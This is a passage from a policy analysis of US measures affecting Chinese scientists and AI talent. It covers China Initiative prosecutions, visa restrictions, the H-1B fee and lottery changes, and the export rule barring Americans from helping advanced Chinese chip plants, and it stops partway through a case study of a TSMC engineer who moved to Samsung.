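Three groups of researchers have tried to measure how the prosecutions affected scientists who were not charged. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities (*Caught in the crossfire*, 2023). Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to do research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them.

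These answers are good evidence of fear, and the last one describes direct harm to American science. They are weaker evidence of what caused the fear, because there was no earlier survey for comparison, frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply, and the survey followed two years of pandemic and attacks on Asian Americans. Many more scientists also think about leaving than leave.

Xie and colleagues therefore also traced departures, using the institutions listed on more than 200 million papers. They counted 900 scientists of Chinese descent who moved from an American institution to a foreign one in 2010, and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to China rose from about half to two thirds. Zhang (2026), in *重启“中国行动计划”？*, a column in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that departures jumped by 75 percent after the programme began and attributes this to the programme. Xie and colleagues,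 however, describe a steady increase that began well before 2018. Over the same years, the number of Chinese scientists in America was growing, and Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories. The investigations may well have caused part of the later rise, but the count cannot show how much.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China before the NIH investigations with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. If the two groups' productivity would otherwise have followed the same trend, a gap that opens after 2018 measures the effect of the new climate. The scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the other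 group, especially when the study accounted for citations. The gap was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and had more joint work with China.

This last result is the best sign that the NIH's campaign did some of the damage, since general hostility between the two countries would have affected all fields more evenly. But the China Initiative began less than three months after the NIH's warning, during a trade war, and the pandemic then cut off travel to China for longer than to most other places. The study can show that working with China came to put American scientists at a disadvantage, but it cannot separate the effect of the prosecutions from that of the other pressures of those years.

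In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had previously published with Americans to those whose foreign co-authors were European. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers fell relative to the second's, as did the standing of their co-authors. The fall was larger for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. The first group also worked less with Americans and moved towards more basic research.

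So the programme may have held back some Chinese science, as its supporters would want. But the loss came from ending open collaboration, and Jia and colleagues found a loss among the American partners too. Some of the fall in quality may also reflect lower visibility, because papers without an American co-author attract fewer American readers. The study covers only the first few years, when Chinese researchers had had little time to find other partners or train their own.

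### How much of this concerns AI

Very little of the evidence concerns AI. The defendants Chen, Hu, Tao and Lieber worked on heat, materials and chemistry. Jia and colleagues studied the life sciences, Aghion and colleagues studied Chinese research as a whole, and Xie and colleagues grouped computer science with engineering.

Two of the prosecutions came closer to AI. In July 2020 officials charged Kaikai Zhao, a graduate student of machine learning at Indiana University, with hiding service in the Chinese military on a visa application. They dropped the case a year later, along with four similar ones against scientists in other fields. Xiang Haitao, who had worked for the seed company Monsanto, pleaded guilty in January 2022 to conspiring to steal an algorithm that advised farmers on soil nutrients. He received a 29-month prison sentence. Neither case involved anything resembling a frontier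 model, and prosecutors closed the programme nine months before ChatGPT was released.

Sheehan and Zhuang provide more direct evidence on AI. They traced leading Chinese-origin researchers and found that the great majority stayed in the United States throughout the programme. Many had probably moved into companies, which do not depend on federal grants and pay far more than universities. The prosecutions may still have led some to drop Chinese collaborators and deterred younger researchers from coming, but they probably did not cause a large loss of established AI talent. There is equally little sign of a large loss of Chinese AI capability, since DeepSeek succeeded with a team trained in China.

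### Attempts to revive the programme

House Republicans began trying to revive the programme soon after it ended. In September 2024, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas told the House that his bill addressed the single greatest threat to Americans, the Chinese Communist Party (Congressional Record, 2024). Judy Chu, a California Democrat, called the old programme "the new McCarthyism", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. She said investigations should be based on evidence of crime, not ethnicity. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not take it up.

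The House Appropriations Committee made the next attempt in September 2025, when it voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to set up a China office again. According to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*, the office was to counter both espionage and influence efforts. Chu, Hirono and colleagues wrote to the negotiators that the money would be misspent because federal agencies had never stopped their work against Chinese espionage. Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, reports that lawmakers removed the instruction before final passage. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations Secure Removal* (2026) attributes the removal to a campaign by 82 groups, which had an obvious interest in claiming the result.

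Gooden had meanwhile reintroduced his bill. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14 to 9 in March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lance Gooden's *Gooden Bill Targeting CCP Espionage, IP Theft Advances to House Floor*, and it reached the House calendar on 15 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would create a "CCP Initiative" in the National Security Division for six years. It repeats the 2018 goal on non-traditional collectors almost word for word, again with researchers in laboratories and universities as the examples. The department would have to keep the programme's resources separate from its work on other hostile states, which would undo Olsen's main change. The bill contains no test of intent or national-security importance like the one Olsen introduced for research cases.

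The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 1468, Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over about five years, mostly for writing reports, because the department is already working on these threats. That amount would pay for hardly any new investigators, and the bill would mainly affect which cases prosecutors choose and what scientists conclude from the name. There is no sign of a floor vote since June.

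The executive branch may have revived much of the programme without new legislation. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an online panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that Fisher described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched clients' homes or stopped clients at the border, but most cases had not led to charges. According to Zhang's column, Fisher also said that officials now rely more on civil suits, cancelled visas and questioning at the border, and that these methods attract less attention and work better.

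Fisher sees the people who need a lawyer, so his impression may overstate the increase, and there is no public database like the one for 2018 to 2021. The recent criminal cases that Zhang describes concern biological samples, not AI, and one of those samples was a form of *E. coli* DNA common in laboratories. But if Fisher is right about the methods, the new campaign will be harder to assess than the old one. When officials cancel a researcher's visa, the researcher has far less chance than Chen, Hu and Tao had to make the government prove its case to a judge.

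Universities can expect more such pressure. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reported that the White House had outlined a research security policy, and AIP's *The Week of Oct 19, 2026* (2026) reported that lawmakers were again looking at security in university research.

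## US visa limits on Chinese students and foreign engineers

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students because of where they had studied or worked. Since 2025 it has also tried to charge employers $100,000 for many of the engineers they hire from abroad. Officials defend the student limits as a way to keep technology from China's military, and the fee as protection for American workers. Both policies affect where AI researchers train and work.

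### Proclamation 10043

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) took effect on 1 June 2020 and bars Chinese nationals from entering on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many researchers) if they have ties to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy. These ties include current funding from such an organisation and any work, study or research there, past or present. The ban exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of Americans, and anyone whose field would not contribute to the strategy. It stays in force until a president ends it, and the Biden administration continued to enforce it, according to Law and Border, an immigration-law website.

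Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of having civilian companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. The proclamation defines it more narrowly, as Chinese action to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use, but names no organisations or fields. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) points out that officials are unlikely to publish a list of them, because China could then work around it. Applicants therefore may not know whether the ban applies to them until a consulate refuses the visa.

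Zwetsloot and colleagues worked out a probable list of universities. It has eleven civilian institutions, all on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Seven of them are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which answer to China's industry ministry and send many graduates to weapons companies or the military. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The other four include the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

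The exemption for harmless fields probably helps few scientists. The technology lists that Zwetsloot and colleagues examined were so broad that every science and engineering subject could count as relevant. The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?* describes a ban based on institutions, with consulates refusing students whether or not their field was sensitive. A Beihang graduate may therefore be refused a visa to study crop diseases, even though a Tsinghua graduate may get one to work on military uses of AI.

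### How many students the proclamation stops

Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that the ban would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, but said they had low confidence in the figure. The eleven universities' reports on what their graduates do next suggest that 2,847 went straight to further study in the United States in 2019. Four of the universities did not report how many went there, so the researchers filled those gaps with an average. The reports also leave out people who worked for a year or two before applying, so the estimated range starts slightly above 2,847. The range equals 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who begin American graduate courses in science and engineering each year.

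The share is smaller among doctoral students, who do much more of the research. Of 5,624 people with Chinese first degrees who completed American doctorates in 2017, 546 (about 10 percent) came from the eleven universities. These figures would rise sharply if officials also counted Tsinghua and Peking University, as some people have urged.

Recorded refusals are lower. According to Law and Border, the State Department had revoked about 1,000 existing visas by autumn 2020 and refused 1,964 applications under the proclamation in fiscal 2021. American consulates in China handled few student applications for much of that year because of the pandemic, so refusals could well be higher in a normal year. The count also leaves out students who never applied because they expected to be refused.

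Some visa refusals come too late to keep much expertise from China. The PIE News describes a doctoral student working on AI for transport who had been in the United States since 2018. In her fifth year she visited her family in China, and a consulate refused her a visa to return, citing the proclamation. She had to continue her course remotely. She had already received most of an American doctoral training, and the refusal made her much more likely to use it in China.

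### The plan to revoke Chinese students' visas

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in critical fields. Around 270,000 Chinese students were in the country. According to the Niskanen Center, the policy's reach depended heavily on how the government defined "critical". A narrow reading would mainly affect graduate students in programmes with clear defence uses, but one that included all 18 entries on the government's list of critical technologies could cover almost all of science and engineering.

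The mass revocation did not happen that summer. In June Trump said that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them. Steptoe's *Declining International Student Flows and American Soft Power* reports that the government revoked more than 6,000 student visas in 2025, but these belonged to students of all nationalities, and the stated grounds were overstays and breaches of American law. The State Department had also paused new student visas while it reviewed its vetting. When interviews restarted, officers reportedly began to screen applicants for hostility to the US government and American culture, which has little to do with technology.

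Rubio's announcement was a statement of intent, made without a new regulation. The State Department did not need one because it already had wide powers to revoke individual visas. Opponents therefore had no rule to challenge. A Chinese student choosing a five-year doctorate has to consider that the policy might change again before they finish.

### The $100,000 fee and the new H-1B selection

Most foreign graduates who take jobs with American companies eventually need an H-1B visa. Employers sponsor the visa for workers with specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree, and it lasts three years with one possible extension (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities are exempt from the cap.

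On 19 September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on H-1B visa petitions. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump's $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* (2025). The fee applied to new petitions for workers who would collect their visas at a consulate abroad, so a company could usually avoid it by hiring a foreign student who had just graduated in the United States. A leading AI laboratory could easily afford the fee for a researcher paid millions of dollars, but a university would find it much harder, since $100,000 is more than most postdoctoral researchers earn in a year.

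Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). Sorokin held that the fee was in effect a tax, which only Congress can levy, and that the government had skipped the public consultation the law requires (Littler's *Federal Court Invalidates $100K H-1B Fee*). On 24 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee during the government's appeal, which it found unlikely to succeed.

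The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265, this time through the normal process, with public comments open until 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). That would answer the objection about consultation, but a judge could still call a charge of this size a tax. Trump also renewed the original order in September, along with further limits on hiring skilled foreigners, although the court's ruling still prevented the government from collecting the fee (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

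The change to H-1B selection has attracted less attention but may matter more to AI companies. Employers request far more visas than the cap allows, and for years the government chose among applications by random lottery. Under a Homeland Security rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, each application enters the lottery one to four times, depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. The department projected that the chance of selection would rise from about 30 percent to 61 percent at the highest of the four wage levels and fall to 15 percent at the lowest. Sorokin's ruling concerned only the fee and did not affect this rule.

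The largest AI companies should gain from the new selection because they pay well above the usual rate for software engineers. New graduates on ordinary salaries and start-ups that pay partly in shares may lose out. The measure is therefore a poor way to limit AI capability, and the government did not present it as one. But it may concentrate foreign AI staff in the few companies that already have the most chips.

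### What happens to the work

When a company cannot bring an engineer to the United States, it may hire an American instead, hire the same engineer abroad, or leave the job unfilled. The economist Britta Glennon studied these responses in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, which links visa records to government data on the foreign offices of American multinationals. She first examined the fall in the H-1B visa cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year, which should have affected companies that had relied heavily on the visas more than similar companies that had not. Employment at the heavily reliant companies' foreign offices grew about 27 percent more than at those of the other companies.

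That comparison could be misleading if the companies that used many visas were already expanding abroad for other reasons. Glennon's second test therefore used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, which randomly determined how many of its workers a company could bring in. Companies hired roughly one extra person abroad for every three visas they lost, and the most international companies hired about nine for every ten. The new jobs were mainly in Canada, India and China, and the effect was strongest in companies that did a lot of research.

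For most companies, offshoring replaced only part of the lost work. But the AI companies most able to hire abroad, Google, Microsoft and Meta, already had research offices in several countries, so they are closer to Glennon's most international group. Today they would probably choose London, Toronto or Bangalore over Beijing. The United States would then lose some jobs and tax revenue from a limit on engineers, but the limit would not necessarily reduce an American company's AI capability or add to China's.

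Other research suggests that the loss to American companies may be small. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won earlier H-1B lotteries with companies that lost, and found that an extra visa did not detectably increase a company's patents. The new worker seemed largely to replace someone else. Their sample included many smaller companies filling ordinary technical jobs, few of which probably resembled designing a frontier model's training run. Neither study examines AI separately.

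The closest evidence on AI researchers is a survey by Zwetsloot and others, published in 2021, of 524 people with papers at two leading AI conferences. Just under half said a country's immigration policies mattered to their decision about where to move, and about a quarter called current immigration difficulties a deciding factor. Far more mentioned professional opportunities. A country with the best laboratories can evidently make immigration quite inconvenient before it loses most of its applicants, but those who only slightly prefer it will go elsewhere.

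The effect of visa limits depends partly on where students go instead of the United States. In a 2024 study, Robert Flynn, Glennon and two colleagues used CVs to follow graduate students of Chinese ethnicity. Between 2016 and 2019 these students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to move to another English-speaking country. Some of the people the United States loses will therefore end up in Britain, Canada or Australia, where they do not directly benefit Chinese laboratories. However, these findings date from before the proclamation and before China had AI companies that rivalled the American ones.

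### Whether Chinese AI researchers still stay

The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a CSET study that found nine in ten Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years after graduating. The study found no sign of a decline in that share through 2018.

The best later evidence comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100 researchers. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, only ten had gone to China, and three had moved to institutions in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven technology giants.

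Those ten were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Even with a stay rate of 87 percent, the loss can therefore be serious if the few who leave include people like Yang. The proclamation would probably not have kept Yang out of the US, because Tsinghua is not among the eleven universities.

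Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had posts in America in 2019, so their results do not show whether younger researchers still come. The United States appears to be doing worse at attracting new researchers than at keeping established ones. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, the share of leading China-educated researchers who work in China nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. Visa rules are only one possible cause. Both countries closed their borders during the pandemic, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between them was still below 30 percent of its pre-pandemic level. Chinese companies also began to train frontier models, so ambitious graduates no longer had to move abroad and work in a second language.

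Students' plans may be changing too. ICAS's *Coming Home* reports a survey in which Chinese students in American science and engineering programmes were about evenly split between staying and going back. A decade earlier, 87 percent had stayed. The survey asked about plans rather than what students actually did, so the real fall may be smaller. It also covers many fields in which American pay is far lower than in AI.

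Another widely quoted figure, an 89 percent fall since 2017 in AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, refers to net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows net flow. *Research and Development* (2026), Stanford HAI's web summary of the yearly index, instead describes a fall in the number of people moving to the country, including an 80 percent drop in the last year alone. The Next Web repeated the 89 percent figure as a fall in "AI-talent migration". Net flow can fall this much with no change in arrivals: if 1,000 people arrive and 900 leave, a rise in departures to 989 cuts net flow by 89 percent.

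The net flow also did not fall steadily after 2017. It peaked at 324.6 in 2022, two years after the proclamation, then dropped to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly moves, so the 2025 value would mean a net gain of about 300 people a year in a country with some 220,000 AI authors and inventors. The latest drop may be partly due to publication delays, since researchers who moved in late 2025 may not yet have published from their new address.

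The main limitation for visa policy towards China is that the data come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI talent only outside China, and the chart has no line for China. The chart is good evidence that the United States has become less attractive to AI researchers from the countries Zeki covers, but weak evidence about Chinese researchers. Skilled workers in general show no such collapse. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026), which covers all fields, found that the United States widened its lead as a destination in 2025.

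### Who built DeepSeek's models

Visa refusals can hold China back only if Chinese laboratories depend on people trained in America. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a Stanford study, tested this on DeepSeek. It looked up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public database of academic publications, and traced the institutions listed on their past work. An update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added two more papers, including the one on the V4 model of April 2026.

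| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Credited authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with a known history had spent their whole recorded careers in China. In the first study, 31 of the 49 with American ties had spent only a year in the United States. The group with American ties was also the most cited, which Zegart and Johnston take as a sign that American universities train some of China's best researchers and then lose them.

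Their data cannot support the second half of that claim. They sampled only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so most of those who had been to America had gone back. The sample leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed in America, at Google or Stanford for example. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a much better guide to retention because it started with people in the United States. It found that few had left.

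The American share is also uncertain because OpenAlex can confuse people with the same name. The supposed American affiliations of DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel-cell manufacturer. One author, Minghua Zhang, is listed as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long been a professor. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in Chinese finance. Such errors add foreign experience that people never had and inflate the citation counts.

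OpenAlex could also undercount American training, because it records only what people have published and would miss someone who took an American master's degree without writing a paper. The author lists also include people who are not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. That finding avoids most of these problems, and it suggests that DeepSeek depended less on American training than Zegart and Johnston's figure of a quarter implies.

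Even if every American affiliation were genuine, a complete ban on Chinese students and researchers could have affected at most 30 percent of DeepSeek's authors with a known history. Proclamation 10043 would have affected far fewer. After the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes, the authors' most common institutions were Peking, Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities, none of which is on the probable list of eleven. Visa refusals clearly could not have prevented R1, although DeepSeek is only one company and Moonshot's history shows that a single returnee can matter a great deal.

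### When a refusal helps and when it backfires

Whether refusing students weakens China depends mostly on how many would have stayed in America. Suppose a share *s* of admitted students stay in America for good, and a returnee with American training is worth *v* times as much to China as the same person trained at home. Admitting 100 students then gives China the equivalent of 100 × (1 − *s*) × *v* home-trained researchers. Refusing them gives China 100, if they all remain there. So refusal weakens China only if *v* is greater than 1 / (1 − *s*).

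If nine in ten students stay in America, refusing them visas weakens China only if American training makes a returnee worth more than ten researchers trained in China. If only half stay, as the students in the ICAS survey expect, a returnee must be worth more than two. This threshold is lower if many refused students move to Britain or Canada, and lower still if those who stay in America send valuable knowledge back to China. It has probably fallen since 2018, because fewer students plan to stay, but Chinese training has also improved, which reduces *v*. For most AI doctorates, it is hard to believe that refusal weakens China. Whether or not it does, the United States loses the students who would have stayed.

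The security case is strongest for a small group to whom these averages don't apply. Trump argued that Beijing uses some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect technology, and that those with links to the military are at high risk of pressure from the state. A graduate of one of the Seven Sons who intends to return to a missile laboratory may learn something in the United States that is more useful for weapons than for science, and will almost certainly leave. The United States loses very little by refusing that person a visa. It also avoids having to prove intent afterwards, as prosecutors had to under the China Initiative. University laboratories are open and have few guards, so the border may be the only practical place to check.

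The argument's weakness is its choice of whom to refuse. A university's name is weak evidence of what a person intends. Students who leave Beihang for an American doctorate may well be the ones who don't want a career in a Chinese weapons company, and a competent intelligence service could recruit at a university that is not on the list. Zwetsloot and colleagues, who took no position on the policy, warned that badly chosen criteria could miss many risky applicants while stopping many harmless ones. Just Security points to a better test in American arms-export rules, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, and business ties. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar access. Consulates would find such a test slower and more expensive to apply to thousands of students than a list of eleven names.

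Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues more broadly that four decades of openness strengthened the American talent system because the United States has been exceptionally good at attracting high performers from China. Ending that openness, in Simon's view, gives up this advantage. The stay rates support the argument for past students but may not hold for current ones, who can now go home to work for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

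Some estimates of the American loss are too large to be useful. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), a research group that favours immigration, estimates that blocking 1,000 doctoral students in a year would cost $210 billion in patents over a decade, or $210 million per student, according to The PIE News. The group's simpler count from 2023 is more convincing. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies, and many of these founders had first come as students.

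Beijing has had companies such as DeepSeek hold senior researchers' passports, which suggests that it wants to keep AI talent in China. Refusing a Chinese AI student a US visa also helps keep that talent there, without Beijing having to restrict travel itself.

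## Barring Americans from working for Chinese chipmakers

In October 2022 the US government forbade Americans to help China's most advanced chip plants. Refusing visas could keep Chinese researchers out of American laboratories, but this US-person rule tried to withdraw some of the expertise that had already reached China. The rule covers chipmaking rather than AI research, but AI developers depend on the chips. It is also a rare modern example of a government ordering its own experts to stop helping a rival's industry.

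### What the rule covers

The rule is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which also limited sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Bureau issued the regulation on 7 October, and the part on US persons took effect five days later. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, a protected refugee or asylee, a company organised under American law, or anyone physically in the United States. The rule covers citizens wherever they live, according to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*. It therefore applies to an American who runs a factory in Shanghai, but not to a Taiwanese or Dutch colleague there who has no American citizenship or residence.

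Americans can still do some jobs at Chinese chip companies under the rule, but they need a licence to ship or transfer equipment, materials or software to an advanced plant, to help arrange this, or to service what the plant already has. These limits apply to items that American export law does not otherwise cover, such as a Japanese machine built without American technology.

A plant counts as advanced if it makes logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16 or 14 nanometre (nm) generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or less, or flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more. In the name of a logic chip generation, a smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. For some listed items, Americans also need a licence if they cannot find out what the plant makes. The Bureau normally refuses applications,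 but it judges them case by case if the plant belongs to a company from the United States or an allied country.

The rule rests indirectly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but does not mention chips. The Bureau argued that advanced chips help in designing such weapons, and that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which chips will end up in them. It therefore notified all Americans that helping to make these chips could amount to supporting a weapons programme. Earlier limits had generally applied only to people who knew about the military use. Morgan Lewis' *Sweeping US Export Controls on Semiconductor Supercomputer Manufacturing in China* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, called the effect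 "sanctions-like", because American sanctions also forbid helping with other people's deals.

The rule at first seemed to threaten almost any American employed at an affected plant. The Bureau narrowed it on 28 October 2022 in a set of answers to common questions, which covered the definitions of a US person and a fabrication "facility", according to the National Law Review. The Bureau explained that the rule applied to people who authorised a shipment, delivered the goods or serviced them, but not to people who did clerical work or carried out someone else's decision. A facility meant the building where advanced production took place, so an American could still work on older chips in the building next door.

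In October 2023 the Bureau wrote much of this guidance into the regulation. It also exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in most allied countries. After that, the rule mainly affected Americans employed by Chinese companies.

### Why officials combined it with equipment controls

Chip plants need their suppliers' engineers long after a machine arrives. These engineers install and tune the machine, replace worn parts and find out why too many chips are failing. A plant that had stocked up on machines before October 2022 could have kept improving its output if these engineers had kept coming. Cutting off service as well as sales makes the machines already in China less useful.

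Chinese plants could also replace American machines with foreign ones. The equipment controls could not stop the sale of machines that contained no American technology, but many foreign suppliers employed Americans. So the Bureau extended the US-person rule to services and to foreign-made items that could produce advanced chips.

The Bureau expected the regulation to bring in about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including 1,600 for advanced chips and computers but only five under the main provision on US persons. That provision could affect many more people, since few will apply for a licence that officials have said they will probably refuse.

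### Who stopped work

Companies reacted in less than a week. On 12 October the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which plants were affected. The American suppliers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the plant of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, took its American engineers off development work.

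Americans were also running some of these companies. The Wall Street Journal searched company filings and found at least 43 US citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had spent years in Silicon Valley before returning to China, so the rule forced them to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship.

Gerald Yin appears to have given up American citizenship to keep working for AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes machines for etching circuits. Yin founded AMEC after working for Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials. Earlier company filings gave Yin's nationality as American, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 gave it as Chinese. The report did not explain the change, but the Bureau meant its rule to cover people like a chief executive who approves deliveries to advanced plants, and someone who gives up American citizenship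 and lives in China is no longer a US person. In such cases the rule makes the United States lose a citizen without hurting the Chinese company.

There is no reliable way to separate the rule's effects from those of the equipment controls, which began within days of it and affected the same plants. In December 2022 the Commerce Department also put YMTC on its Entity List, which cut the company off from most American supplies, so missing engineers alone cannot explain its later difficulties. Comparing Chinese companies that had many American executives with those that had few would not isolate the rule's effects either, because the equipment controls helped the companies that the US-person rule was most likely to hurt. AMEC's revenue, for example, nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, largely because Chinese plants could no longer buy some American machines and needed local ones.

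The early withdrawals must have delayed some installations and repairs. The 2023 exemption later allowed many Americans working for foreign suppliers to return, where other rules permitted it. Individual careers make it easier to judge how much a chipmaker gains or loses when engineers move.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung

Liang Mong-song, an electrical engineer with a doctorate from Berkeley, joined Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1992 and became one of its leading process developers. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) attributes his departure to being passed over for promotion. When TSMC's head of research retired in 2006, the company split the job between two other people and moved Liang to a project on older technology. Liang resigned in February 2009, agreeing not to work for a competitor for two years.

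Six months later Liang was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, a Samsung-supported university in South Korea. Liang taught one three-hour class a week but spent 340 of 630 days in the country. TSMC's lawyers found that the classes took place at Samsung's training institute and that the ten students were experienced Samsung employees. In July 2011, a few months after the agreement expired, Liang became chief technology officer of the Samsung division that makes logic chips.

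Later that year, TSMC asked a court to stop Liang from revealing its secrets, giving Samsung information about its researchers, or working for Samsung. The court granted the first two requests but refused the third because the two years had passed (TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015)). In May 2014 an appeal court granted the third request, barring Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015.

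According to a review of the rulings by the Taiwanese judge Lu Wei-han (2026), the appeal court held that Liang might already have infringed TSMC's secrets, or was at least highly likely to, and that banning him from working for Samsung was the only way to protect them. The court stressed that the facts were unusual and warned that applying the same reasoning to every such case could restrict employees' freedom to work too much. Press reports turned the ruling into a finding of theft, which 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business* attributed to Taiwan's top court.

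The reasoning resembles the American doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a court may keep someone from a new job because they could not do it without using a former employer's secrets. The doctrine addresses tacit knowledge, which a court cannot order an engineer to forget. But Lu found no Taiwanese case that an employer had won by relying on it. A federal court in California rejected the doctrine in 1999 as contrary to the state's policy of letting workers change jobs freely. AI laboratories in California would therefore find it hard to obtain an order like TSMC's.

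What Samsung gained from Liang is harder to establish than where he worked. TSMC gave the court an expert report that used electron microscopes to compare four generations of chips. Samsung's 65 nm chips looked like those of IBM, which had supplied Samsung's technology. Its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, with seven key process steps nearly identical. In December 2014 Samsung began mass production of 14 nm chips with FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the surface like fins. TSMC did not expect to mass-produce its equivalent, at 16 nm, until the second half of 2015. Liang had worked on FinFETs at TSMC and held patents on them.

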